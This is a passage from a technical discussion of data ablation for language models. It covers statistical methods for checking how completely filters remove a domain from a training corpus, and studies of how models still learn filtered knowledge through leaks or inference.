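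Lawyers have struggled with this problem for decades, because a large lawsuit can require them to search millions of company documents. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested how well a defence team could search just under 40,000 documents with IBM word-search software. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for further searches until they stated in writing that they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

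Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of manageable size would have contained very few relevant documents. Instead, they sampled groups of documents that seemed likely to contain many of the missed ones and sent the samples to the lawyers, who thought they were reading ordinary search results. Over the 40 requests measured, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. The 20% is an upper limit, because the groups they didn't sample may have contained other relevant documents.

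The lawyers had seen only the documents that the searches found, and about four in five of those were relevant. In *STAIRS Redux*, a look back at the experiment, Blair (1996) connects their mistake with the "fallacy of abundance", an earlier researcher's name for the belief that a search that finds so much can't have missed much.

Many of the missed documents referred to their subject only implicitly. One request concerned an accident, which the people involved tended to call an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. In another search, for documents about "trap correction", Blair and Maron found four other names for the same system, including "wire warp" and "air truck". They ran out of time after more than 40 hours of searching, and had no reason to think they had found them all.

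The 20% figure is weak evidence about modern filters. The searchers often required four or five words to appear together, since a single word could return over 10,000 documents, more than anyone would read. A filter that deletes texts automatically doesn't have this limit. As Blair recounts, the computer scientist Gerard Salton replied in 1986 that such recall was typical of working systems and even rather good. That may be a fair defence of the software, but it doesn't explain why two experienced lawyers overestimated their recall almost fourfold.

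When Blair and Maron sent the lawyers the same documents again weeks or months later, the lawyers never changed a judgment from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse. They had written the requests and knew what they needed the documents for. This suggests that the person who wrote the rulebook should make the final decision on doubtful texts.

### The elusion rate and the rule of three

The *elusion rate* is the share of the kept pile that consists of traces, so a lower rate is better. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes it, in the context of legal document search, as the precision of the documents that nobody reviewed.

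If a share $p$ of the kept pile consists of traces, the probability that $n$ random texts contain none is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, an experimenter can set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations. They said it was valid for more than 30 cases. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below 1%.

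The biology word list of O'Brien and colleagues left about 375 million documents unflagged. If someone read 3,000 of them at random and found no trace, the upper limit on the elusion rate would be 3/3,000, or 0.1%, and the pile could still contain

$$0.001\times 375{,}000{,}000=375{,}000$$

traces. To bring the limit down to 1,000 traces, readers would need

$$n=\frac{3\times 375{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000}=1{,}125{,}000$$

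documents without a single trace among them. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, put a reviewer's speed at about 300 documents a day. At that speed, one person would need over ten years without a day off. One trace in the sample would also raise the limit, from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Whether 375,000 possible misses are too many depends on how many documents the filter removed. For the biology word list, that many misses would give a recall of about 91%, as calculated earlier, which many developers would accept. If the target domain were rarer and the filter had caught 400,000 documents, the same clean sample would guarantee a recall of only about 52%. If a single leaked document could spoil an experiment, no sample of realistic size is large enough to rule out a leak.

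A sample of customary size can be less informative than it looks. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), legal reviewers developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents because that number gives an estimate within two percentage points at 95% confidence. In a corpus of 375 million documents, a margin of two percentage points is 7.5 million documents.

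A small sample can also make a filter look perfect. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes a search that returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant ones among the 100,000 it doesn't return, so its true recall is 25%. If someone reads 100 documents from each group and estimates recall from them, the estimate averages 31%. About one time in twenty, the sample of unreturned documents contains nothing relevant, and the estimated recall is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to take small samples. Reporting the upper limit from the rule of three removes that incentive, because a smaller sample with no relevant documents gives a higher limit.

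### What an elusion test can miss

In *technology-assisted review*, people label documents as relevant or not, and a program learns from the labels which documents to show them next. The team stops when few relevant documents are turning up, and often runs an elusion test to estimate how many remain among the documents nobody read. They then estimate recall by dividing the number of relevant documents they found by the estimated total, including those that remain.

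This estimate assumes that every earlier label was right. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for legal document specialists, shows how much that can matter with an invented case. Reviewers have marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and four million remain unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 2% of them, or 80,000, are relevant, which gives a recall of

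$$\frac{250{,}000}{250{,}000+80{,}000}\approx 76\%$$

Samples from the other two piles then show that only 90% of the documents marked relevant really are, and that 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant too. The corrected recall is

$$\frac{225{,}000}{225{,}000+300{,}000+80{,}000}\approx 37\%$$

O'Halloran and colleagues found gaps of this kind in a real lawsuit, over the failure of an Irish insurance company. Barristers used a commercial review tool to search 169,000 documents for material on ten topics. For six of them, an independent reader also judged samples from every pile, without knowing how anyone had labelled the documents before. The figures are the recall of the commercial tool by each method:

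| Topic | Samples from every pile | Elusion test, original reader | Elusion test, independent reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

With the original readers, the elusion test overstated recall on five topics by 16 to 36 percentage points and understated it on topic 4. O'Halloran and colleagues suspect that readers tend to find nothing when they know the review is nearly over and the sample should contain nothing relevant. But independent readers of the same samples did little better overall, so expectations can't be the whole explanation. Some caution is warranted because two members of the team developed the rival tool that won the comparison. However, ACEDS reports a similar result from a law firm's June 2026 study, in which an elusion sample indicated 100%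 recall and a blind reading of documents from the whole collection indicated 64%. Contract reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant, and those documents were not in the pile that the elusion test sampled.

In an ablation, a classifier or a person may review the flagged texts and return some of them to the corpus. The corpus then contains both these cleared texts and texts that no filter flagged. On average, a cleared text probably contains far more traces of the removed domain than an unflagged one. An experimenter who samples only the unflagged texts will miss every mistake the reviewers made.

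The rule of three also assumes that the reader recognises every trace. If readers recognise only 65% of traces, finding none in 3,000 documents means the corpus could still contain up to about 577,000, rather than 375,000. A reader who mistakes one harmless text in 1,000 for a trace will report about three traces in a clean sample of 3,000, so a second person should check every find.

The experimenter can measure the reader's recall by mixing known traces into the sample. If the reader finds 45 of 50, the experimenter should multiply the estimate of traces in the kept pile by 50/45. The known traces also give the reader a reason to stay alert. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, build blind assessment into the review for similar reasons, and argue that a recall estimate is valid only if it uses independent judgements.

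### Sampling where traces are likely

A random sample of the kept pile consists mostly of texts that nobody would suspect. In *stratified sampling*, the experimenter divides the pile into groups, called strata, and reads a larger share of the groups where traces are likely. If group $s$ has $N_s$ texts, and a reader finds $r_s$ traces among $n_s$ of them, the estimated total is

$$\hat{T}=\sum_s N_s\,\frac{r_s}{n_s}$$

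Blair and Maron found their rich groups by relaxing the original searches. If a search required four terms, they looked at documents that contained some of the terms but not all. The biology word list flags documents with at least two terms, so the obvious group to examine is the documents with exactly one. Another is the texts that scored just below a classifier's threshold.

Suppose five million of the 375 million documents fall into these groups, and readers have time for 3,000:

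| Part of the kept pile | Documents | Read | Traces found | Estimated traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 5 million | 2,000 | 40 | 100,000 |
| Everything else | 370 million | 1,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 1.1 million |

Each near miss that someone reads represents 2,500 documents, so the 40 traces represent 100,000, with a margin of error of about 30,000. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have included only about 40 near misses, with an average of less than one trace among them.

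However, stratified sampling sets a weaker limit on the number of traces in the rest of the pile. Finding no traces in a sample of 1,000 documents from the rest would still be consistent with up to 1.1 million traces there, about three times the limit that a clean random sample of 3,000 would set for the whole pile. A single trace in the 1,000 would add 370,000 to the estimate. Stratified sampling is therefore good at measuring traces that the filters nearly caught, but bad at finding a chess story that every filter scored near zero. An experimenter who worries mainly about such stories should spend more of the reading time on low-scoring texts.

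The groups don't need sharp borders. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoStop, which gives every document a chance of selection that depends on its rank. It divides each find by that chance, so a trace with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 traces. The memory AutoStop needs grows with the square of the number of documents, and 15,000 documents already take about 20 gigabytes. A large web corpus would therefore need a simpler version with a few dozen groups.

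### Estimating from the overlap of two filters

Ecologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. For example, they might catch, mark and release some fish from a lake, then make a second catch later. If half the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

Two filters can play the part of the two catches. If the first finds $n_1$ traces, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

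$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one filter finds 800 traces, another finds 600, and 480 appear in both sets. The estimated total is 800 × 600 / 480 = 1,000 traces. Together the filters have found 920, so about 80 remain. People have to check at least a sample of the flagged texts first, or the counts will include false alarms.

Nobody has to read the kept pile, which makes the method attractive, but it works only if the filters' errors are independent. The invented corpus of a million traces from the discussion of joined filters shows what happens otherwise, because its implicit references are hard for both filters. The keyword filter finds 896,000 traces and the embedding filter 860,000, with 804,400 in common. The estimate is

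$$\frac{896{,}000\times 860{,}000}{804{,}400}\approx 958{,}000$$

This is close to the true total of a million, but it greatly understates how many traces remain. The two filters together found 951,600 different traces, so the formula implies that about 6,300 remain, when the true number is 48,400. Traces that are hard for both filters to find hardly affect the overlap, so the estimate omits most of them. The estimate would be far too high if one filter were for English and the other for Russian, because they would find very few of the same traces.

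With three or more filters, the experimenter can use the traces that only one or two of them found. Bron and colleagues use an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao to decide when a review can stop, with several classifiers in place of repeated catches. In simulated reviews, it did well on several collections. In its simplest form, if exactly one filter found $f_1$ traces and exactly two filters found $f_2$, the number that all of them missed is at least about

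$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Adding the model-based filter to the invented example gives $f_1\approx 51{,}300$ and $f_2\approx 142{,}300$, so the formula puts the residue at about 9,300 traces. About 19,000 traces escape all three filters, so the estimate is still too low by half, though much less misleading than the one from two filters. If every filter misses a whole class of traces, no formula that uses only the filters' finds can detect it. The estimate is best read as a minimum, and a large estimate is good evidence that the filtering isn't finished.

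### Planting known traces

A direct way to measure recall is to add texts with known traces of the domain to the corpus before filtering and count how many the filters remove. If the filters catch all of 300 planted texts, the rule of three gives a recall of at least 99% for texts of that sort. The test takes very little reading, whatever the size of the corpus.

Recall measured on planted texts depends on which kinds of text were planted. Suppose 200 are chess articles and 100 are stories about unnamed games. If the filters catch every article and 70 of the stories, overall recall is 90%, but a different mix of articles and stories would change that figure. Separate figures, 100% for articles and 70% for stories, are more useful. Even these apply only to texts like the planted ones, just as the 98% recall reported for the biology word list applies only to texts like those in its test set.

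Someone who hasn't seen the filters should write or choose the texts to plant in the corpus, and the people who build the filters shouldn't see those texts before the test. Whoever plants them has to keep a list so that, before training starts, the experimenter can delete any that the filters missed.

The traces can also come from the corpus itself. In the Target method, described by Bron and colleagues, people read random documents until they have found ten relevant ones. An independent search then starts from scratch and stops when it has found all ten. A search with 70% recall would find all ten only $0.7^{10}\approx 2.8\%$ of the time, so finding them is good evidence that recall is higher. Because these traces are drawn at random, they are as varied as those in the corpus. But if one document in 1,000 is about chess, people must read about 10,000 documents to find ten, and probably few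 of the ten would be implicit references.

The 2026 proposal to train a model without any discussion of consciousness includes a planting test, in which an independent person would try to sneak mentions of consciousness past the filters. Since people disagree about what consciousness covers, the planter and the builders would have to use the same rulebook, or they could disagree about whether a missed text counted as a mention. The proposers expect the whole data preparation, including the use of language models to find the texts, to cost about $30,000 for a first dataset and about $1 million for a model with a trillion parameters.

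O'Halloran and colleagues report costs that work out at roughly €2 per document read by a barrister. At that price, reading the 1,125,000 clean documents needed to lower the limit to 1,000 traces in a pile of 375 million would cost over €2 million, and the corpus for a trillion-parameter model would probably be much larger. A few hundred well-chosen planted texts would cost far less. Most should be of the kinds that proved hardest in earlier checks, such as fiction that assumes an inner life without mentioning one.

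## How knowledge survives filtering

A model trained on a filtered corpus may still know something about the target domain, either because some of the domain's text slipped past the filters or because the model inferred the knowledge from other texts. Both are problems for a developer who wants to remove the knowledge, but a better filter can fix only the first. A researcher testing whether a model can form a concept it was never taught hopes to find such inference, but leaked text would invalidate the experiment.

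### Telling a leak from an inference

If a model trained on a corpus filtered to remove chess still answers that a bishop moves diagonally, the obvious first step is to look for that fact in the documents the filters kept. The search should cover other languages and descriptions that never name the game. It is easier than the original filtering because it only has to find texts from which someone could learn how a bishop moves, while the filters had to recognise anything about chess.

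The model may have learned nothing from a remaining text that contains the filtered knowledge. To test whether the texts found by a search were the source, the experimenter has to remove them all, retrain the model and repeat the question. A control run with an equal amount of random text removed instead shows how much the answers would have changed anyway. If the knowledge disappears only when the suspicious texts are removed, they were probably its source. If it remains, the model may have inferred it, or the search may have missed other texts. Each further round of searching and removal that leaves the answer intact makes inference more likely, but requires another full training run.

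An easier way to judge whether a model read something or inferred it is to consider the kind of knowledge involved. Nobody could deduce from books on other subjects that a certain chess opening is called the Sicilian Defence, so a model that names it has almost certainly read the name. But a model could work out that a piece with more freedom to move is worth more. Names, dates and exact figures therefore point to text that got through the filter, while rules and relations could have been either read or inferred. Knowing how a bishop moves is weak evidence of either, because a piece can only move in a few simple ways and the model might have guessed.

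### Foreign languages in English corpora

GPT-2's French is an early, well-documented example of knowledge surviving a filter. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) removed non-English pages from a collection of web text and trained GPT-2 on the remaining 40 gigabytes. They then showed the model a few pairs of English and French sentences and tested whether it could translate. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English and 5 from English into French. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5 from French into English.

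Radford and colleagues had not expected GPT-2 to produce any French. When it produced some, though poor, they ran a language detector on its training corpus and found 10 megabytes of French, or 0.025% of the text. That is about twenty novels' worth, and roughly 1/500 of what researchers normally used to train comparable translation systems. Some of the French appeared on English pages beside its translation. On one page, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. A filter that works on whole documents would correctly classify that page as English and keep it, including the French.

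Radford and colleagues didn't remove the French text and retrain, but French vocabulary is mostly arbitrary, so a good deal of it must have been in the training data. As they point out, GPT-2 could draw on its very strong English when translating into English, so its higher score in that direction doesn't mean that it understood French twice as well as it wrote it.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, also found non-English text in six corpora that developers had used as English text. Their estimates range from about 300,000 non-English tokens in a collection of books to 406 million in C4, even though C4's developers had used a classifier to remove other languages. The detector behind these estimates misclassified some English text as non-English. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 lines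 it had flagged in a collection of stories, 55 were English, many of them bits of dialogue.

They then tested how well English models could label words in other languages as nouns, verbs and so on. The training text of RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, included about 38 million tokens of German. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal representations labelled 91–93% of German words correctly, depending on model size, compared with 82% for a baseline that gives each word its most common label. The training text included only about 7,000 tokens of Basque, and the classifier labelled 72–73% of Basque words correctly, below the baseline's 78%. Across some fifty languages, RoBERTa's accuracy rose with the amount of training text in each language (a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7) and depended less on how closely the language's grammar resembled that of English.

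A leak would produce this pattern, since a model that relied on resemblance alone wouldn't benefit from more German in its corpus. It is still only a correlation. Blevins and Zettlemoyer called retraining on verified English text the obvious next step, but doubted that anyone could verify so much text.

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) retrained models using the training corpus of PaLM, a Google model that could translate although nobody had deliberately given it translations to learn from. The corpus was multilingual by design. They found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in it, covering English and 44 other languages, but only 0.34% of the documents, or parts of documents, contained a pair.

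They then trained small versions of PaLM on four corpora of equal size, replacing more of the foreign text each time. The scores are average BLEU for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, without any examples in the prompt:

| Removed from the corpus | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Texts with translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
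| All texts that mix English with another language | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Everything detected as non-English | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Texts with translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. When all detected foreign text was removed, that model could hardly translate. The larger model kept 72% of its score under the same conditions.

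Briakou and colleagues do not settle how the model did this. A larger model might learn more from the fragments of other languages that the language detector missed, or it might make better use of similarities between languages. The model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, which fits both explanations. French, for example, shares many words with English, and a detector is also more likely to miss a French phrase in an English page than a Chinese one.

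Leaked foreign text probably explains much of the English-only model's ability to translate. Blevins and Zettlemoyer estimate that 0.22% of the corpus of T5, another English model, was in other languages. At that rate, the English-only model's training data of about 105 billion tokens would have included about 230 million foreign tokens. Briakou and colleagues used a different detector, so the true number could be very different. A better test would compare how well the model translates words that look alike in both languages and words that don't. A model relying on resemblance could translate the French *nation*, but would have little basis for translating *chien* ("dog").

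Whatever explains the difference between the two sizes, an experimenter who trained only a one-billion-parameter model would have concluded that the filter removed nearly all ability to translate. That conclusion would have been badly wrong for the eight-billion-parameter model.

### A model that should stop at 1930

A date sets an unusually sharp boundary for a target domain. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. One purpose is to see whether such a model could arrive at later ideas by itself, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theory of computation Alan Turing published in 1936. Any text from after 1930 that remains in the corpus is therefore a trace of the target domain.

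Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus with a document-level classifier that looks for anachronistic *n-grams* (short runs of words). The phrase "Prime Minister Churchill", for example, could show that a text dates from the 1940s. The filter missed enough text for the model, talkie, to learn about the decades after the corpus's cutoff date. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what he had signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws. It also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

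The model's answer can only come from leaked text. A well-informed reader in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but not that he would sign an Agricultural Adjustment Act. The answer dates that law and one other to 1935, but both are from 1933, so the model may have seen only scattered references to them.

According to Levine and colleagues, modern text can enter such a corpus when a library catalogue misdates a document or when an old book includes a later introduction or footnotes. For instance, a publisher might reprint a novel from 1890 with an introduction written in 1960, and the catalogue might list the whole volume under 1890. A filter that judges whole documents would probably miss the introduction for the same reason that it would miss two pages on chess in a physicist's biography. Some phrases are also ambiguous. "President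 Roosevelt" can refer to Franklin Roosevelt, but it is also normal in a text from 1905, when Theodore Roosevelt was president.

Levine and colleagues don't report which documents the model learned about the New Deal from, and nobody can yet say whether footnotes or false dates let more of this knowledge through. They are working on better classifiers for the next version. Their claim that such models are "contamination-free by construction" is true only to the extent that the filter works.

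The leaks also make talkie's successes harder to interpret. Levine and colleagues gave several models trained on text from before 1931 a few example programs in Python, a language from 1991, and asked them for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a small share, and all the correct programs were single lines or slight changes to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The examples supply nearly everything needed for this, so talkie could have done it without a leak. If a later version wrote a long program or described Turing's machine, the New Deal answer would be a good reason to search the corpus for leaks before concluding that the model had worked it out itself.

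### Grammar without examples

Experiments on grammar give better evidence of reconstruction, because a computer can parse every sentence and so remove a construction far more thoroughly than a topic. Linguists distinguish *direct evidence*, meaning examples of the construction itself, from *indirect evidence*. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) explains that indirect evidence requires the learner to infer what is grammatical from other sentences.

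In *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) removed the direct evidence for 15 sets of constructions from a Wikipedia corpus of about three million sentences, then tested models trained on the rest. For example, one filter removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase. The model then had to choose between "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". It could get this right without such subjects in its training data if it had learned that verbs agree with the main noun and if the data included phrases like "a sketch of lights" in other positions.

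Patil and colleagues trained 160 small models of two types, each with about 67 million parameters. For Transformers, the type behind today's language models, removing the direct evidence lowered accuracy on the matching tests by 4.6 percentage points on average, to 68.8%. Guessing gives 50%, so the Transformers kept about four fifths of their advantage over chance.

The losses varied widely around the average. The filter for prepositional phrases removed 18.5% of all sentences but lowered the Transformers' accuracy by only 7.9 points. Another filter removed sentences in which words like "ever" follow "only", as in "Only Bill would ever complain". These were just 0.09% of the corpus, but accuracy fell by 29.3 points. The amount of text removed is evidently a poor guide to how much a model can infer from the remaining text. Patil and colleagues couldn't always predict this from the grammar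 either. They saw no obvious source of indirect evidence for rules about phrases like "at least", yet the models judged these fairly well without direct examples.

Leaks could explain part of this result too. The filters relied on automatic parsing, which makes mistakes. When Patil and colleagues ran the filters on the test sentences, the filters caught between 92% and 100% of them, depending on the construction. The filter for prepositional phrases caught 99.5%. If it did equally well on the corpus, and everything it removed was a real example, it missed about 2,800. The true number could be higher, because Wikipedia's sentences are longer and harder to parse than the test sentences. But Patil and colleagues deliberately made the filters broad enough to remove doubtful cases, so it could also be lower.

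Their experiment shows that the models could use indirect evidence but not which sentences provided it. Dai and colleagues, who removed such sentences and retrained, found them with *influence functions*. These estimate how a model would change if one training sentence were missing, without training a new model:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\,q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

Here $f$ measures how badly the model does on a set of grammar questions, $\hat\theta$ is its weights, $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the weights it would have without sentence $i$, and $N$ is the number of training sentences. The vector $g_i$ gives the direction in which moving the weights changes the error on sentence $i$, and $q$ gives the same for the grammar questions. If the two directions agree, learning the sentence also helps with the questions. The matrix $H$ corrects for how sharply the training error curves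 in each direction. The formula is only a rough approximation for a real language model, so Dai and colleagues checked it by retraining.

Researchers ranked every sentence in the corpus by its influence on each of 15 points of grammar. Among the 60,000 most influential sentences, direct examples made up at most 34% for one point and less than 19% for the others. The models' competence therefore rested largely on sentences that a filter for the construction would have kept. These sentences shared slightly more words with the test questions than random sentences did, but they differed more in structure, meeting some of the conditions in the filter's definition 4.7 times as often.

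That similarity makes it hard to tell leaks from inference. A sentence that meets most of a filter's conditions may be a real hint or a direct example the parser misread. The retraining corpus also still contained the direct examples, so the experiment shows that hints matter when direct examples are present, but it is weaker evidence of how much a model could learn from hints alone.

It is uncertain how well this carries over to other knowledge. Dai and colleagues report that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* found only weak generalization, and they list several studies in which models failed to generalize to a construction. Grammar is a favourable case for reconstruction because the same few rules appear in nearly every sentence. Chess has some of this regularity, as the models trained on games without checks showed, but chess history has very little.

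Influence functions could also help find leaks. An experimenter could rank the documents that passed the filter by their influence on a suspicious answer, then have someone read the top few hundred. This might find the story of the man who tips over his king, which contains no keyword to search for. So far, Dai and colleagues have done this with models of 67 million parameters and about 2.4 million sentences, and a corpus of 400 million documents would take far more computation.

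### Facts assembled from hints

Facts can also be spread over several texts, none of which states them. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a language model can infer such a fact during training, without seeing the hints together in a prompt. In one of its five tasks, researchers fine-tuned a model on statements giving the distances between named cities and a city identified only by a code name. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it.

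Paris is the only city about 340 kilometres from London, 880 from Berlin and 1,050 from Madrid. The model identified it without ever receiving the distances together with a request to solve the puzzle, and without writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models trained on the results of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function connecting them.

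*Connecting the Dots* presents this as a problem for anyone who censors dangerous knowledge from training data, since implicit hints can remain scattered across documents. The result is suggestive, but the task was easier than it would be after a data ablation, for two reasons. The fine-tuning data contained only hints, whereas in a pretraining corpus a few hints would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. The models had also finished their ordinary pretraining, so they had already learned about Paris and its location and only had to connect the code name with the city.

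A clean ablation of Paris would also remove the name. A model might infer from train timetables and weather reports that a large city lies in the north of France, but it couldn't name the city. If an experimenter removed chess in the same way, the model might describe a game partway between chess and shogi without being able to name any openings.

The models, which date from 2024, connected the hints unreliably, particularly the smaller ones. More capable models would probably manage harder cases, so an experimenter planning a large training run can't assume that the large model will fail to connect the hints because a small one did.

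### Text from models that know the domain

The experimenter's own tools can put the target domain back into the corpus. Talkie's training text comes from printed pages, and conventional software for reading scans makes so many errors that models learn only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Newer systems built on language models read more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts. A system that fills in a smudged line with predicted text may add knowledge that the author couldn't have had. That knowledge would appear only in the transcription, so searching the original book wouldn't reveal its source.

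Filtered knowledge can also enter a model during training after pretraining. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues used question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, and then trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour in anachronistic ways. The seven-billion-parameter version spoke in lists afterwards, like a modern web article. If a model trained this way shows knowledge of an unexpected concept, the experimenter should repeat the test on the version from before it was trained on the conversations.

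Someone could search those conversations for modern facts, but the search would not detect subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's unrelated output. Tang and colleagues found that subliminal learning works well only when the teacher and student start as copies of the same model. Claude and talkie did not, so ordinary statements about the modern world are a much more likely source of leaks in talkie's case.

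The condition matters more when an experimenter needs text to replace the removed documents. The twin model already exists and can generate text in the style of the corpus, but that text could pass knowledge of the target domain to the filtered model. The twin was trained on that domain and, in a careful ablation, started from the same random weights as the filtered model, which is close to the condition under which subliminal learning works best. Tang and colleagues tested this only with a preference for an animal, so it is unclear how much knowledge of a field could pass this way. Still, the twin is easy to avoid, because human text from other subjects would work as well.

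### Why not remove every hint

A filter can't guarantee that a model will lack the knowledge, because even if the filter removes all text of the kinds it recognises, the model may infer the knowledge from what remains. An experimenter might try to remove the text that allows these inferences too, but the same text usually supports other knowledge.

When Dai and colleagues removed indirect evidence for one point of grammar, accuracy on that point fell by a median of 11.4 percentage points compared with a model trained on the full corpus. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 percentage points on other points in the same branch of grammar, and by 0.4 on points in other branches. The damage was fairly well contained, but it was greater for related points. Each removal took out about 2.5% of the corpus for a single narrow point of grammar. Dai and colleagues chose that size themselves, and there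 is no reason to think that it covered all the indirect evidence.

Filtering out a whole field of knowledge can do much more damage to neighbouring fields. Shilov and colleagues tested a stricter Wikipedia filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It barely reduced the model's knowledge of biology any further, but it greatly reduced its knowledge of those other fields. Evidently, either most of the biology the model still knew didn't come from the extra articles the stricter filter removed, or the model could replace them with other material.

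In the chess example, the manuals for shogi and xiangqi would have to go first, because they contain the idea of trapping a royal piece. Texts on draughts explain capturing and taking turns on a board of squares, and the lesson on minimax explains how to weigh one move against another. Reports of battles describe sacrificing a weaker unit to save a stronger one. The model would lose games, much of programming and a good part of history long before the last hint of chess was gone. It might also fail to understand a question about chess for reasons unrelated to chess.

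The experimenter has to decide which inferences are acceptable and write them into the experiment's rulebook before training. If the shogi manuals stay in the corpus, it would not be surprising for a model to guess the aim of chess, but if it knew the name of a chess opening, that would still need an explanation.

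## Testing whether the trained model lacks the domain

A filtered model may fail a chess test because it lacks chess knowledge, because it is weak in general, or because it misunderstood the questions. An experimenter can separate these explanations by training comparison models and by using several tests, since each test can give misleading results for different reasons.

### The twin and the control

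The comparison needs a *control model* as well as the twin, which trains on the full corpus. The control trains on a corpus missing as much text as the filtered one, but the missing text is unrelated to the target domain. All three models should start from the same random weights and train on the same number of tokens.

Suppose the twin gets 60% on a chess test with four options per question, the control 57% and the filtered model 31%. Removing that much text of any kind lowered the score by 3 points, and removing the chess text in particular lowered it by another 26. Without the control, the experimenter would attribute the whole 29-point drop to the missing chess text.

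Random documents are the easiest to remove for the control, but they differ from chess documents in more than subject. If the removed chess text was mostly well-edited books and club newsletters, the text removed for the control should be books and newsletters about something like gardening. None of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues report is a control of this kind, but they did about as well as the twin on general tests, so the smaller corpus probably did little harm.

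Marosi and Antal ran such a control in their chess experiments. The skill of replying to check appeared much later when they withheld 90% of the training signal for those replies, but it appeared on time when they withheld the same amount of signal from randomly chosen moves.

They measured "later" by *background loss*, the prediction error on everything except the withheld skill, and compared models with the same background loss rather than at the same training step. This is useful when one run goes worse than another for unrelated reasons, because the experimenter can compare the weaker model with an earlier snapshot of the stronger one. But it hides any contribution the removed text makes to other subjects. If chess books also improve a model's general reasoning, matching the models on background loss will remove that effect from the comparison.

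A single run of each model may not be enough. Marosi and Antal withheld 70% of the signal for countries' capitals from a seven-billion-parameter model, then repeated the experiment from a second random start. The measured effect typically differed between the two runs by 0.31 in log odds, or about 36% in the odds of a correct answer.

### What replaces the removed text

To keep the token counts equal, the experimenter has to fill the gap left by the removed documents. If they repeat the remaining text after removing 8.4% of the corpus, the model gets about 9% more training on every other subject. Shilov and colleagues' filtered Wikipedia models improved at general knowledge in this way.

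Replacing the removed documents with new ones can change the result more. In one version, O'Brien and colleagues did this in the last part of training, using scientific documents that their classifier had cleared, so that the share of science stayed about the same. This is sensible for a developer, but the comparison with the twin then measures the combined effect of removing one set of documents and adding another. That model scored higher than its twin on general tests, which removing biology alone is unlikely to explain.

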